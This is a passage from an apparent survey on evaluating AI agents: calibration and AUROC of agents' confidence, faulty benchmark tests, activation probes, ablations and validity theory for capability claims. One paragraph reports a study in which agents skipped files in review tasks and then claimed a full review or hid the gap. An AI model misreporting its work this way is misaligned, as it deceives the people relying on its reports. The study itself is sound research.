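new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

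The researcher chooses a and b so that the new numbers fit the known successes and failures as closely as possible. When Kaddour and colleagues did this with the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex gave after the work, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But when a is positive, a higher score always converts to a higher probability, so the order of the tasks does not change and AUROC stays at 0.58.

The calibration error of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks. When the scores barely separate successes from failures, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat and converts almost every score to about 35%. The rescaled agent is then much like agent A, which was perfectly calibrated but didn't help in choosing what to review. The paper also doesn't describe fitting the curve on one set of tasks and testing it on another, so the error on new tasks would probably be higher.

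Fitting the curve also requires labels, which here came from the hidden tests. A company using an agent on a new family of tasks has no such labels. It could have experts mark a sample, but estimating a success rate of 35% to within 10 points takes about 90 independent tasks, and more if the tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Even then, the company would have corrected the average but still wouldn't know which results to trust.

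Labels can be more useful if the developer trains the agent on them. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model to state its chance of eventual success at every step of ALFWorld's household tasks. The reward was based on the Brier score, with each attempt's final outcome as the label. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a version trained only to give its confidence in the right format.

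The trained agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and could recognise them from the first step. It still struggled to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so its confidence is more useful for deciding which tasks to pass to a person than for choosing among several attempts. Hathidara also found that simple clues can match trained confidence. In an experiment on recorded ALFWorld runs, training raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68, but a predictor using only the step number and output length reached 0.79.

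Privileged information can improve calibration too. Wiedmann and colleagues gave some agents a tool that scored their current work against the reference solution, and the error in their predicted scores fell sharply. Telling agents to verify their work did not have this effect. Detailed task instructions also reduced the error, and a user could supply those to a deployed agent, which would not have the scoring tool.

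### How much could faulty tests explain?

Tests that reject correct work make an agent look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues saw this on τ-bench, where an earlier review had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks. Agents' calibration looked clearly better on the other 26 tasks than on all 50.

SWE-bench Pro has the same weakness. OpenAI audited its public tasks and judged about 30% of them faulty. Kaddour and colleagues do not estimate the effect on their results, but we can calculate a rough upper limit. Suppose that 30 of their 100 tasks had faulty tests, and that GPT-5.2-Codex solved all 30 but the tests rejected every solution. Its true success rate would be 65% rather than the measured 35%. Even then, the average prediction of 73% would be 8 points too high.

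The same calculation leaves at least 25 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro (77% against 52%) and 4 for Claude Opus 4.5 (61% against 57%). For the estimates made after looking for bugs, it leaves 10 points for Gemini and none for the other two.

The limit assumes that the sample has the same share of faulty tasks as the whole public set, but a random draw of 100 could contain more. The chance of drawing at least 38, which could account for GPT-5.2-Codex's whole gap, is about 4%. The chance of drawing at least 34, which could account for Claude's, is about 20%. The limit is otherwise very generous to the agents, because some of the faulty tests are too lenient rather than too strict, and agents that fail at least half of the sound tasks are very unlikely to solve every faulty one.

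Faulty tests also make the ranking look worse than it is. In the extreme case, 30 of GPT-5.2-Codex's 65 recorded failures would really be successes. If its confidence on those 30 was typical of its successes, comparing them with the other successes would give 0.5 on average, and the observed 0.58 would be a mixture:

0.58 = (35/65) × true AUROC + (30/65) × 0.5

The true AUROC would then be about 0.65, which is better than chance but far from reliable enough for deciding which patches to accept.

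### Moving a calibrator to new work

A developer might fit a calibrator on tasks with known results and use it on a new family. Suppose a predictor marks 75% of successful attempts and 25% of failed ones as promising, and the rest as doubtful. The developer fits the calibrator on a family where 60% of attempts succeed. In the new family only 20% succeed, but the predictor still marks the same shares of successes and failures as promising.

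| | Familiar family: 60 of 100 succeed | New family: 20 of 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Promising attempts that succeed | 45 of 55 = 82% | 15 of 35 = 43% |
| Doubtful attempts that succeed | 15 of 45 = 33% | 5 of 65 = 8% |
| Confidence the predictor reports | 82% or 33% | 82% or 33% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Someone who relied on the 82% would be wrong more often than right. The ranking is as good as before, so a report that gave only AUROC would not show the problem.

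The developer could correct the numbers by multiplying the odds of success by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old, here (20/80) / (60/40) = 1/6. The 82% corresponds to odds of 4.5, which become 0.75, or 43%. But the developer would need labels from the new family to learn that 20% of attempts there succeed.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, report a similar pattern in real data. Their calibrator uses 48 features of an agent's run, such as how the model's word probabilities change between steps and how sure it is at the end. They fitted it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and applied it to the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. The calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for a calibrator fitted on the harder exam, but AUROC was the same to within 0.001. They attribute this to the change from multiple-choice to open-ended reasoning. A fall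 in the success rate could also explain it.

More varied training worked better. The researchers fitted a "general agent calibrator" on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, which was not one of the seven.

| Calibrator tested on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's word probabilities at the last step, no fitting | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Fitted on one other domain (two versions) | 0.255 and 0.258 | 0.273 and 0.268 | 0.620 and 0.619 |
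| General calibrator | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |
| Fitted on GAIA itself | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

The general calibrator had the lowest calibration error, lower even than that of the calibrator fitted on GAIA. This is encouraging for developers who have no labels from the new tasks. However, it ranked runs less well than the GAIA calibrator, and its Brier score of 0.245 is only just better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Its predictions therefore gave little information about individual runs.

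Calibration may hold up better when the agent changes but the tasks stay the same. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, September 2026) audited a predictor that follows an agent's run and stops the run once it is at least 95% confident of success or failure. Cao fitted the predictor on nine models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified and tested it on a tenth model's, holding out each of the ten in turn. Its predictions of success averaged 97% confidence and were right 95% of the time, while its predictions of failure averaged 96% confidence and were right 85% of the time.

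Some errors were larger than the overall figures suggested. Predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were right only 78% of the time. Cao adjusted for each model's success rate with the odds correction described above, and two errors remained after every further check. Predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were about 14 points too confident, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too confident. There was no sign of a broad failure across agents. Neither error was confirmed on Terminal-Bench, where the predictor made no predictions of success for GPT-5 mini and too few predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 to tell.

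This result is fairly encouraging for anyone replacing one model with another on familiar work, provided they check the new model separately. It is weak evidence about new task families, because all ten models attempted the same 500 tasks and the predictor may have learned which ones are hard. The odds correction also used the new agent's real results, so Cao could use it to diagnose errors, but a company without labels could not use it to fix them.

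The benefits of training a model to judge itself may not carry over fully either. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual questions. The models' confidence followed their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains it followed how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model that reliably made the same mistake would report high confidence in it. Some benefit can still transfer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to give one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after answering. On two sets of questions unlike the training data, this method had the lowest calibration error of those compared. Both studies tested question answering, and an agent's confidence estimates have more ways to go wrong over a long run of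 actions.

### Results on newer models

The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones do not all err in the same direction. *AgentTime* (October 2026) compared agents' predicted scores with their hidden-test scores on the coding benchmark ProgramBench. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and their predictions correlated only weakly with their scores on individual tasks.

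In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated itself, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. It predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. These agents predicted a score rather than a probability of success, so the results are not strictly calibration errors. They do suggest that a correction fitted to one model could make another model's estimates worse, since lowering every estimate by 20 points would help GPT-5.5 but make Opus 5 less accurate.

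An agent's account of what it did can also mislead. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read all the files. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. This is a problem for anyone who judges confidence from an agent's final report, because the report may not disclose that the review was incomplete.

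### The case for reporting calibration

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, because two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one flags its errors. The paper checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none gave a calibration score. Adding one takes little extra work for a benchmark that already marks each attempt as a success or failure, since the evaluator only has to ask the model for its confidence and record it.

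Flagging errors requires discrimination as well as calibration, as agent A shows. A leaderboard that listed only ECE would also be easy to game, because a developer could have the agent state its average success rate every time. Reporting ECE and AUROC beside the success rate would expose this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the confidence values are meaningful as probabilities. This matters when a company compares the chance of failure with the cost of a review. If the company can review only a fifth of its agent's work, the ranking of tasks by confidence matters more, because it determines which fifth to check.

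## What mechanistic results show

Researchers can look inside an agent for signs of success or failure instead of asking it how confident it is. Their findings are called mechanistic results. Some concern a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A researcher might find that certain activations predict whether a coding agent will fix a bug, or might change the activations and see whether the agent behaves differently. The other results concern a part of the agent system, such as its memory, its planner or the verifier that checks its work. A researcher removes or replaces the part and runs the same tasks again.

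Activation studies and memory-removal studies can't replace each other. Developers can't learn whether an agent needs its memory by finding activations that predict success, or learn what the model did with its stored notes by removing the memory and seeing the score fall. Activation studies also require access to the model's weights, so most of them use small open models.

### Training and testing a linear probe

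A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every short piece of text. A linear probe is a simple formula that makes a prediction from one such list. To build one that predicts success, researchers usually take four steps:

1. They run the agent on many tasks and grade each attempt.
2. They record the activations at a fixed point, such as the end of each command the agent writes.
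3. They fit one weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for successes and low for failures.
4. They test the formula on attempts they left out of the fitting.

The formula is the same kind of curve as in Platt scaling, with many inputs instead of one:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The language model doesn't change. The grades usually come from hidden tests, so fitting the probe requires privileged information, but using the probe afterwards does not.

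A probe can score well even if the model never worked out the answer, because activations contain a great deal of information about the text and a flexible probe may learn the answer from that. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task to detect this. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

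| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small network's 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same network did nearly as well on random labels. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% versus 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0).

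### Information that the model may not use

A selective probe shows that the information is in the activations, but the model may not use it when choosing what to do. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely example in ALFWorld's household tasks. Probes were trained to predict what an action would do before the agent took it, such as whether an object would end up clean. The hardest cases were actions with the same wording but different results depending on the situation. On these, a probe given only the wording did no better than chance, and a probe on an untrained network with random weights was right 65% to 68% of the time. Probes on the real model were right more than 97% of the time, even before the model had any training on ALFWorld.

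An agent trained on demonstrations had equally readable activations but won only 60.4% of unseen games. After further training it won 91.8%. These win rates alone don't prove that the agent had failed to use the information in its activations, since winning also takes planning. A more direct test used 812 pairs of goals, with both goals in a pair set in the same situation but calling for different actions. For example, an agent holding a dirty cup should go to the sink if the goal is a clean cup on the table, but not if any cup will do. Before the further training, the agent chose correctly for both goals in only 19.5% of pairs. More than half of its errors were actions that would have suited the other goal, which suggests that it was following habit.

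To find out what information an agent uses, researchers have to change something and observe the effect, which they can do without examining the model's internals. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that learn about their surroundings from a written description and a list of permitted actions. It changes the description, the list or both, and compares the agent's responses. Two agents with the same success rate may rely on different sources, and one that uses only the list could struggle in a new environment that doesn't provide one.

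### Predicting success in Bash, SQL and Python

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla applied probes to coding agents built on three small open models: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. The agents worked in a Bash command line, queried SQL databases or wrote Python functions, with up to ten turns per task. Their success rates ranged from 22.5% to 71.3%.

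The main probe takes the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, and reduces the average to 64 numbers before fitting the formula. It leaves out the final "submit" command so that it can't just learn how successful agents end their runs. The table gives the AUROC range across the three models. The middle column shows the calibrator from *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, which uses 48 features of the word probabilities.

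| Environment | Tasks | Average word probability | 48 features | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 200 | 0.482–0.627 | 0.575–0.743 | 0.650–0.814 |
| SQL | 1,014 | 0.454–0.702 | 0.726–0.800 | 0.788–0.842 |
| Python | 971 | 0.509–0.555 | 0.645–0.684 | 0.711–0.784 |

The probe beat the 48-feature calibrator in eight of the nine combinations of model and environment. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about success that the word probabilities miss. The size of the benefit varied. For DeepSeek on Bash, the probe's Brier score was 0.167, only slightly better than the 0.174 from always predicting the average success rate of 22.5%.

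The result from Mammen and colleagues applies to new tasks of a familiar kind, for which the developer already has hundreds of graded attempts. They divided the tasks into five parts separately for each model and environment, and tested the probe on one part after fitting it on the other four. A probe tested on SQL had therefore always trained on about 800 other SQL tasks attempted by the same model. This supports a much narrower claim than their conclusion that the approach offers a safeguard for agents "deployed in real-world environments".

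The existing recordings could have been used to test a probe in a new environment, by fitting it on Bash and SQL runs and testing it on the same model's Python runs. Claiming that the probe works as a safeguard would also require evidence that acting on its warnings improves results, because stopping a run that would have succeeded does harm.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe can predict failure by detecting either that the task is hard or that this particular run is going wrong. In the study by Mammen and colleagues, each model attempted each task once, so every comparison between a success and a failure was also a comparison between two tasks. The AUROC therefore doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

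Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, separated them in October 2026 by using repeated attempts. One of their examples has two tasks from Django, the web framework, which the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. Now take a predictor that never looks at a run. It gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance. The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs:

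- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 1 pair, it is the other way round, and the predictor is wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task. These are ties, which count as half.

The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although the predictor uses no information about any run. When only attempts at the same task are compared, its AUROC is 0.50.

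The general formula is:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

The weight w, the share of pairs that come from the same task, is 18% in the example but shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In the studied collections it was below 0.07%, so an ordinary AUROC gives almost no information about whether a predictor can detect a failing run. On one collection, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate scored 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks.

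The researchers also trained probes to predict the outcomes of attempts by two open models, each of which had tried 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times. The probes read the models' activations after one, three, five and ten turns. When comparing attempts at the same task, they did little better than chance (0.5), with an average AUROC of 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The method passed two checks, scoring 1.000 when the researchers planted the outcome among the inputs and about chance when they shuffled the labels. Probes could also identify which repository the agent was working in, sometimes perfectly. Because some repositories have harder tasks than others, a probe could use this information to predict outcomes across tasks.

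These results rule out a strong early signal for the two models tested, but not a weak one. For one model, the study had enough data to exclude a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more. An agent that will make a mistake on turn 30 may show no sign of it on turn 5, and other predictors in the study did improve later in the run. Failures were also easier to predict for weaker agents. Among 17 models in another collection, predictors that used the run's text and actions had a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

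This makes an earlier, more optimistic study, *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), hard to interpret. It used probes to stop failing runs early. After a single round in a crafting game, a probe predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86. In the best case, stopping runs cut the text the agent would have generated by 60.2%, with a target of letting 90% of successful runs finish. The researchers kept all attempts at a task in the same fold, so the probe was never tested on a task it had trained on, but it could still learn what hard tasks look like. Their models were small, so the probe may also have picked up real signs of a failing run. With four or eight attempts at each task, the researchers could have checked this by calculating a within-task AUROC, but they report only the pooled figure.

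Knowing which tasks are hard can help a developer solve more of them on a fixed budget. In replays of recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues chose tasks by cost and estimated difficulty, and one model solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. The difficulty estimates came from another model's attempts at the same tasks, so a developer would need a similar record of attempts. Adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs did not help in the same kind of test. To help, it would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, but the early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

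### Probes on unfamiliar material

Most research on whether probes transfer concerns true and false statements or answers to questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to recognise true statements. Probes from the fourth layer onwards were almost perfect on simple statements, but those in layers 4 to 10 mislabelled nearly all the versions containing "not". Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds. Someone who chose a layer by its score on simple statements could therefore have picked one that fails on statements with "not".

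Probes can also fail to transfer between subjects and datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers mostly relied on different combinations of activations for different tasks, and transferred only when those combinations were similar. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that switching to a different set of exam questions reduced probe performance more than changing the specialty or the style of language.

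More varied training data can help a probe work on more kinds of material. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one kind of truthfulness often failed on others, and some did worse than chance. A single probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them, but this doesn't show that it would work on a kind missing from its training data.

Robotics has a more direct test on unseen tasks. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways to predict that a robot was about to fail. One method, SAFE, uses the model's activations. ActProbe uses the robot's planned movements instead, so despite its name it isn't a probe in the sense used above. Its two main signals are how much the latest plan differs from the previous one and how large the planned movements are. The table gives AUROC in the first quarter of a run, averaged over the four combinations of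 robot model and simulator with unseen tasks.

| Detector | What it reads | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (best overall version) | Activations | 0.765 | 0.648 |
| ActProbe | Planned movements | 0.760 | 0.738 |

The two did equally well on familiar tasks and differed only on unseen ones. The researchers suggest that activations mix the robot's behaviour with the appearance of the scene, so a probe learns details that don't carry over. They also tested ActProbe on one held-out task at a time, so that differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't raise its score. After training on a full set of pick-and-place tasks, it averaged 0.86. Run-level failure may be easier to detect in robots, whose movements become visibly erratic, than in coding agents.

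Performance was much worse on a real robot, where ActProbe was right in 6 of 12 trials on one task and 5 of 12 on another, compared with 2 and 3 for SAFE. A detector that always raised the alarm would be right on every failure, and one that never did would be right on every success, so one of the two would be right in at least 12 of the 24 trials, compared with 11 for ActProbe. The result supports the claim that ActProbe did better than the other detectors, but not the paper's claim that it transferred successfully from simulation.

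### Moving a model's internal state to another task

Stronger activation studies change the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, asked whether a model stores information in one compact form that many later operations can use. They tested two models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on three families of text task: relations between entities, the state of a simple program, and logical proofs.

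Suppose two programs have both stored the number 5, but the next instruction would change it in only one of them. A probe for the current value can't tell the programs apart. The researchers therefore recorded the activations before choosing the next operation, then compared how the model would respond to many possible operations. They fitted a compact code that predicted these responses and copied the code from one example into another. If the model uses the code, its answer should change in the expected way while everything else stays the same.

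| Source of the copied code | Combined score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Same task family | 0.88 |
| Different task family | 0.78 |
| Random example, same strength of change | 0.53 |

Blocking the routes through which the model appeared to use the code removed 74.9% of the effect, while blocking similar control routes removed 15.0%. A probe alone couldn't provide this evidence, because it only reads activations.

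The researchers also fitted the code on two families and tested it on the third without refitting. This was the hardest of the changes they tried, which included new operations and new combinations of operations. They limit their conclusion to the models, task families and operations they tested, and note that tool use may be different. They also checked the method on 16 small networks whose structure they knew. It identified 14 correctly, but wrongly found a shared code in one of the 12 networks that lacked one, a false positive rate of 8.3%, above the 5% they had set as acceptable.

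### Removing or replacing part of an agent

An ablation is an experiment that removes or disables one part of a system. The evaluator runs the agent with and without the part and keeps everything else the same, including the model, tasks, tools, time limits and grader. If the score changes more than chance would explain, removing or disabling the part caused the change under those conditions.

Rai built the simulated office so that each part could be switched on or off in this way. One part was a set of hints that the agent reads before writing a script that calls the tools. The hints describe what each tool returns, such as a list of invoices and the names of its fields. Another part was the trained tool selector. The table gives success rates on the same 119 tasks.

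| Model | Scripts without hints | Scripts with hints | Hints and trained selector | Hints and reference tool list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 97.5% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Gemma | 66.4% | 89.1% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Nemotron | 16.0% | 55.5% | 67.2% | 68.1% |

The hints raised Nemotron's success by 39.5 points and Gemma's by 22.7, and both gains held up when Rai allowed for the tasks coming from only 21 families. Qwen hardly needed the hints, so their benefit depends on the model. The selector also appeared to help Gemma and Nemotron, but the difference in Rai's main measure, which also counts cost and speed, was not statistically significant even after another 119 tasks.

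The last column shows scores with an oracle tool selector, which gets its answers from the evaluator. These scores are an upper limit on what better tool selection could achieve with the rest of the system unchanged. The trained selector missed a necessary tool in 3 of the 119 tasks.

The score with the reference list is a ceiling that can help a developer decide what to work on next. Nemotron scored 67.2% with the trained selector and 68.1% with the reference list, so perfecting the selector would gain about one point, and most of the remaining failures must have another cause. Gemma could still gain up to 6.7 points from a better selector.

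A part can also matter even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose an agent has two verifiers that catch the same bugs. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged because the other still catches them, but removing both lets the bugs through. Experiments on activations have the same problem, since a model may reach the same answer another way when researchers block one route.

The choice of test tasks can also hide an effect. EVOKE trains an agent to rank the same actions under different goals. When Guo and colleagues replaced the ranking with simple imitation of good actions, success fell only from 92.1% to 91.4% on familiar games, but from 91.8% to 84.3% on unseen ones. Testing only on familiar games would have made the ranking look almost irrelevant. The unseen games involved the same six kinds of household task, so these results don't show what the ranking contributes on a new task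 family.

Task success may also be too crude a measure of what a part of an agent does. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks and then quizzed them about their surroundings, with 1,967 questions across 30 environments. Task success often predicted quiz results poorly, and existing memory systems did little to help agents build an accurate picture of their environment. A claim that a memory system helps an agent understand its environment therefore needs a test of understanding as well as a higher task score.

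### When a mechanism is a reason to expect transfer

Mechanistic results can help explain why an agent should succeed on a new task family. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent succeeds on familiar tasks because of a particular mechanism.
2. The new family requires the same mechanism.
3. The mechanism will also operate on the new family's inputs.
4. The agent can do everything else the new family requires.

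If all four premises are true, the agent should succeed. A probe gives little support for the first because the model may not use what the probe reads. Interventions and ablations give much stronger support. Establishing the second requires analysing the new tasks. The third and fourth are difficult to establish without trying the agent on at least some of those tasks. Probes have failed on negated statements and new exam questions, which is a reason not to assume the third.

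EVOKE shows how such an argument could work. After training, the agent chose an action that suited the wrong goal in only 6.4% of decisions, and Guo and colleagues attribute its better results on unseen games to choosing by goal instead of by habit. If they are right, the training should help most in families where the same situation calls for different actions depending on the goal, and less where the agent fails because it can't read a circuit diagram. An evaluator can test both predictions on families the agent has never seen.

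An explanation that survives such tests makes a small number of held-out families more informative. Suppose an agent succeeds on three new families, and ablations show that it needs the same planning component in all three. The evaluator then has a reason to expect success on a fourth family with similar planning demands. From the three scores alone, the evaluator could only guess which features of the tasks mattered. Evaluators can also use the explanation to look for likely failures. If an agent depends on a list of permitted actions, they should test it in an environment without one before it is deployed.

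## How to match a claim to its evidence

In an invented example, a company announces that its new agent "can handle office administration". Its study found that the agent passed the hidden tests on 68% of tasks from 12 task families that its developers already knew. A verifier, which checks the agent's work before submission, added 9 percentage points to that score. The agent's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.04. All three results could be right and the announcement still wrong, because office administration includes many kinds of work that the study left out.

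### The five parts of a capability claim

Other people can check a capability claim only if they know what would count against it. For that they need five pieces of information. In the invented study, these are:

- The system is one version of a model, in one scaffold, with the verifier switched on.
- The population of tasks is new tasks from the 12 families, such as adding up invoices or moving a meeting.
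- The information and tools are the written request, the company's office software and 20 minutes per task.
- The measure of success is that one submitted attempt passes every hidden test.
- The degree of certainty is 68%, give or take about 4.5 points.

The announcement gives only the first of these and replaces the second with something much larger. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities* similarly asks evaluators to define the concept they are measuring, the context and the metric, and to separate what they observed in particular cases from what they infer about a population.

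The settings that announcements omit can greatly affect an agent's results. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five settings of their scientific agents: the information in the prompt, whether the agent used reasoning, whether it was told to check its answer, the time limit and the model size. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished and others didn't. The information in the prompt had a larger effect than any other setting, including the time limit and model size. All three models came from the same Qwen series, so model choice might have mattered more with a wider range. In this experiment, a claim that mentioned only the model would have left out the most important setting, and a claim based on one run could have depended heavily on luck.

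### Validity theory

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for much longer, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a "construct". They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of predictions linking it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can therefore support one inference but not another.

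One of their examples applies closely to unseen task families. A questionnaire about vocational interests had a separate scale for each occupation, and most students with high engineering scores were engineers 19 years later. That result alone gives little reason to trust the scale for artists. But if researchers followed up thirty scales and all of them predicted careers, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first. Similarly, success on one new task family gives little evidence about the next, but success on thirty varied ones gives good evidence.

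Forty years later, Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways for a test to go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, as 12 families do for office administration. Or it can let something irrelevant affect the scores. Irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low, as when a history exam penalises poor readers, or when a hidden test demands a function name that the task never mentioned. Irrelevant easiness makes them too high, as when a student already knows the passage in a reading test, or when an agent finds the paper that contains the answer. (Protocol validity is a condition against this last fault.)

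Michael Kane turned the theory into a procedure, beginning with a 1990 report, *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. As *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes it, the evaluator first writes down every inference between the score and the decision, then looks for evidence for each one. *Validation of educational assessments* lists four such inferences. For the office agent they would be:

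1. The grader's verdicts reflect whether the work was right.
2. The score on these tasks reflects how the agent would do on other tasks the test could have included.
3. Performance in the test reflects performance in a real office.
4. That performance is good enough to justify using the agent.

Strong evidence for three of these can't make up for a failure in the fourth. The company's announcement assumes the third without testing it.

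Most AI benchmarks have gaps of this sort. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, and reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

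Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply the theory to claims about AI. They first ask whether a claim concerns a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, or a construct. Their main example is GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, from which people draw three claims of increasing width:

- The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. This is close to what GPQA measures, so the evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover those subjects well.
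- It can answer specialised scientific questions in general. This needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other assessments, such as real graduate exams.
- It has a general ability to reason. This is a construct, and needs evidence that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and don't just reflect knowledge or memory.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how to look for that last sort of evidence. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together, and the pattern should also distinguish mathematics from other abilities. The second requirement matters because a newer model often beats an older one at almost everything, so two benchmarks can rank models the same way without measuring the same ability.

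Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against discarding an imperfect test. GPQA can still support the first, narrower claim even though it doesn't establish general reasoning.

### A fixed benchmark and a wider population

Even the narrow claim about the office agent is ambiguous, because the 68% could describe the tasks in the study or other tasks like them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out this distinction in AI 800-3, a 2026 publication on evaluation statistics. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that publication, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The two estimates may be almost equal, but the second is less certain because a different sample of questions could have given a different score.

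Suppose the office study had 300 tasks, 25 from each family, and the agent tried each task once. Its success rates by family, in per cent, were 96, 96, 92, 92, 88, 76, 72, 60, 52, 40, 32 and 20. Suppose also that, in reruns, the agent always solves 180 of the tasks, never solves 72, and solves each of the other 48 half the time.

| What the 68% describes | What could have come out differently | 95% margin |
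|---|---|---|
| The same 300 tasks | Luck on each attempt | ±2.3 points |
| New tasks from the same 12 families | Luck, and the choice of tasks | ±4.5 points |
| Tasks from other families, if the 12 were a random sample | Luck, the choice of tasks and the choice of families | ±17 points |

For the top row, only the 48 uncertain tasks can change the score. Their results vary with a standard deviation of √(48 × 0.25) = 3.5 tasks, or 1.15 points, and doubling that gives roughly the margin. For the bottom row, the family scores have a standard deviation of 26.8 points:

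standard error = 26.8 / √12 = 7.7 points

margin = 2.2 × 7.7 = 17 points

The multiplier is 2.2 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only 12 families. (This is the same loss of information that the effective number of tasks measures.)

Even a margin of ±17 is too narrow for the company's announcement. The 12 families are not a random sample, because the developers tuned the agent on them. The score on other families may be much lower, and nobody can calculate how much lower from these 300 tasks.

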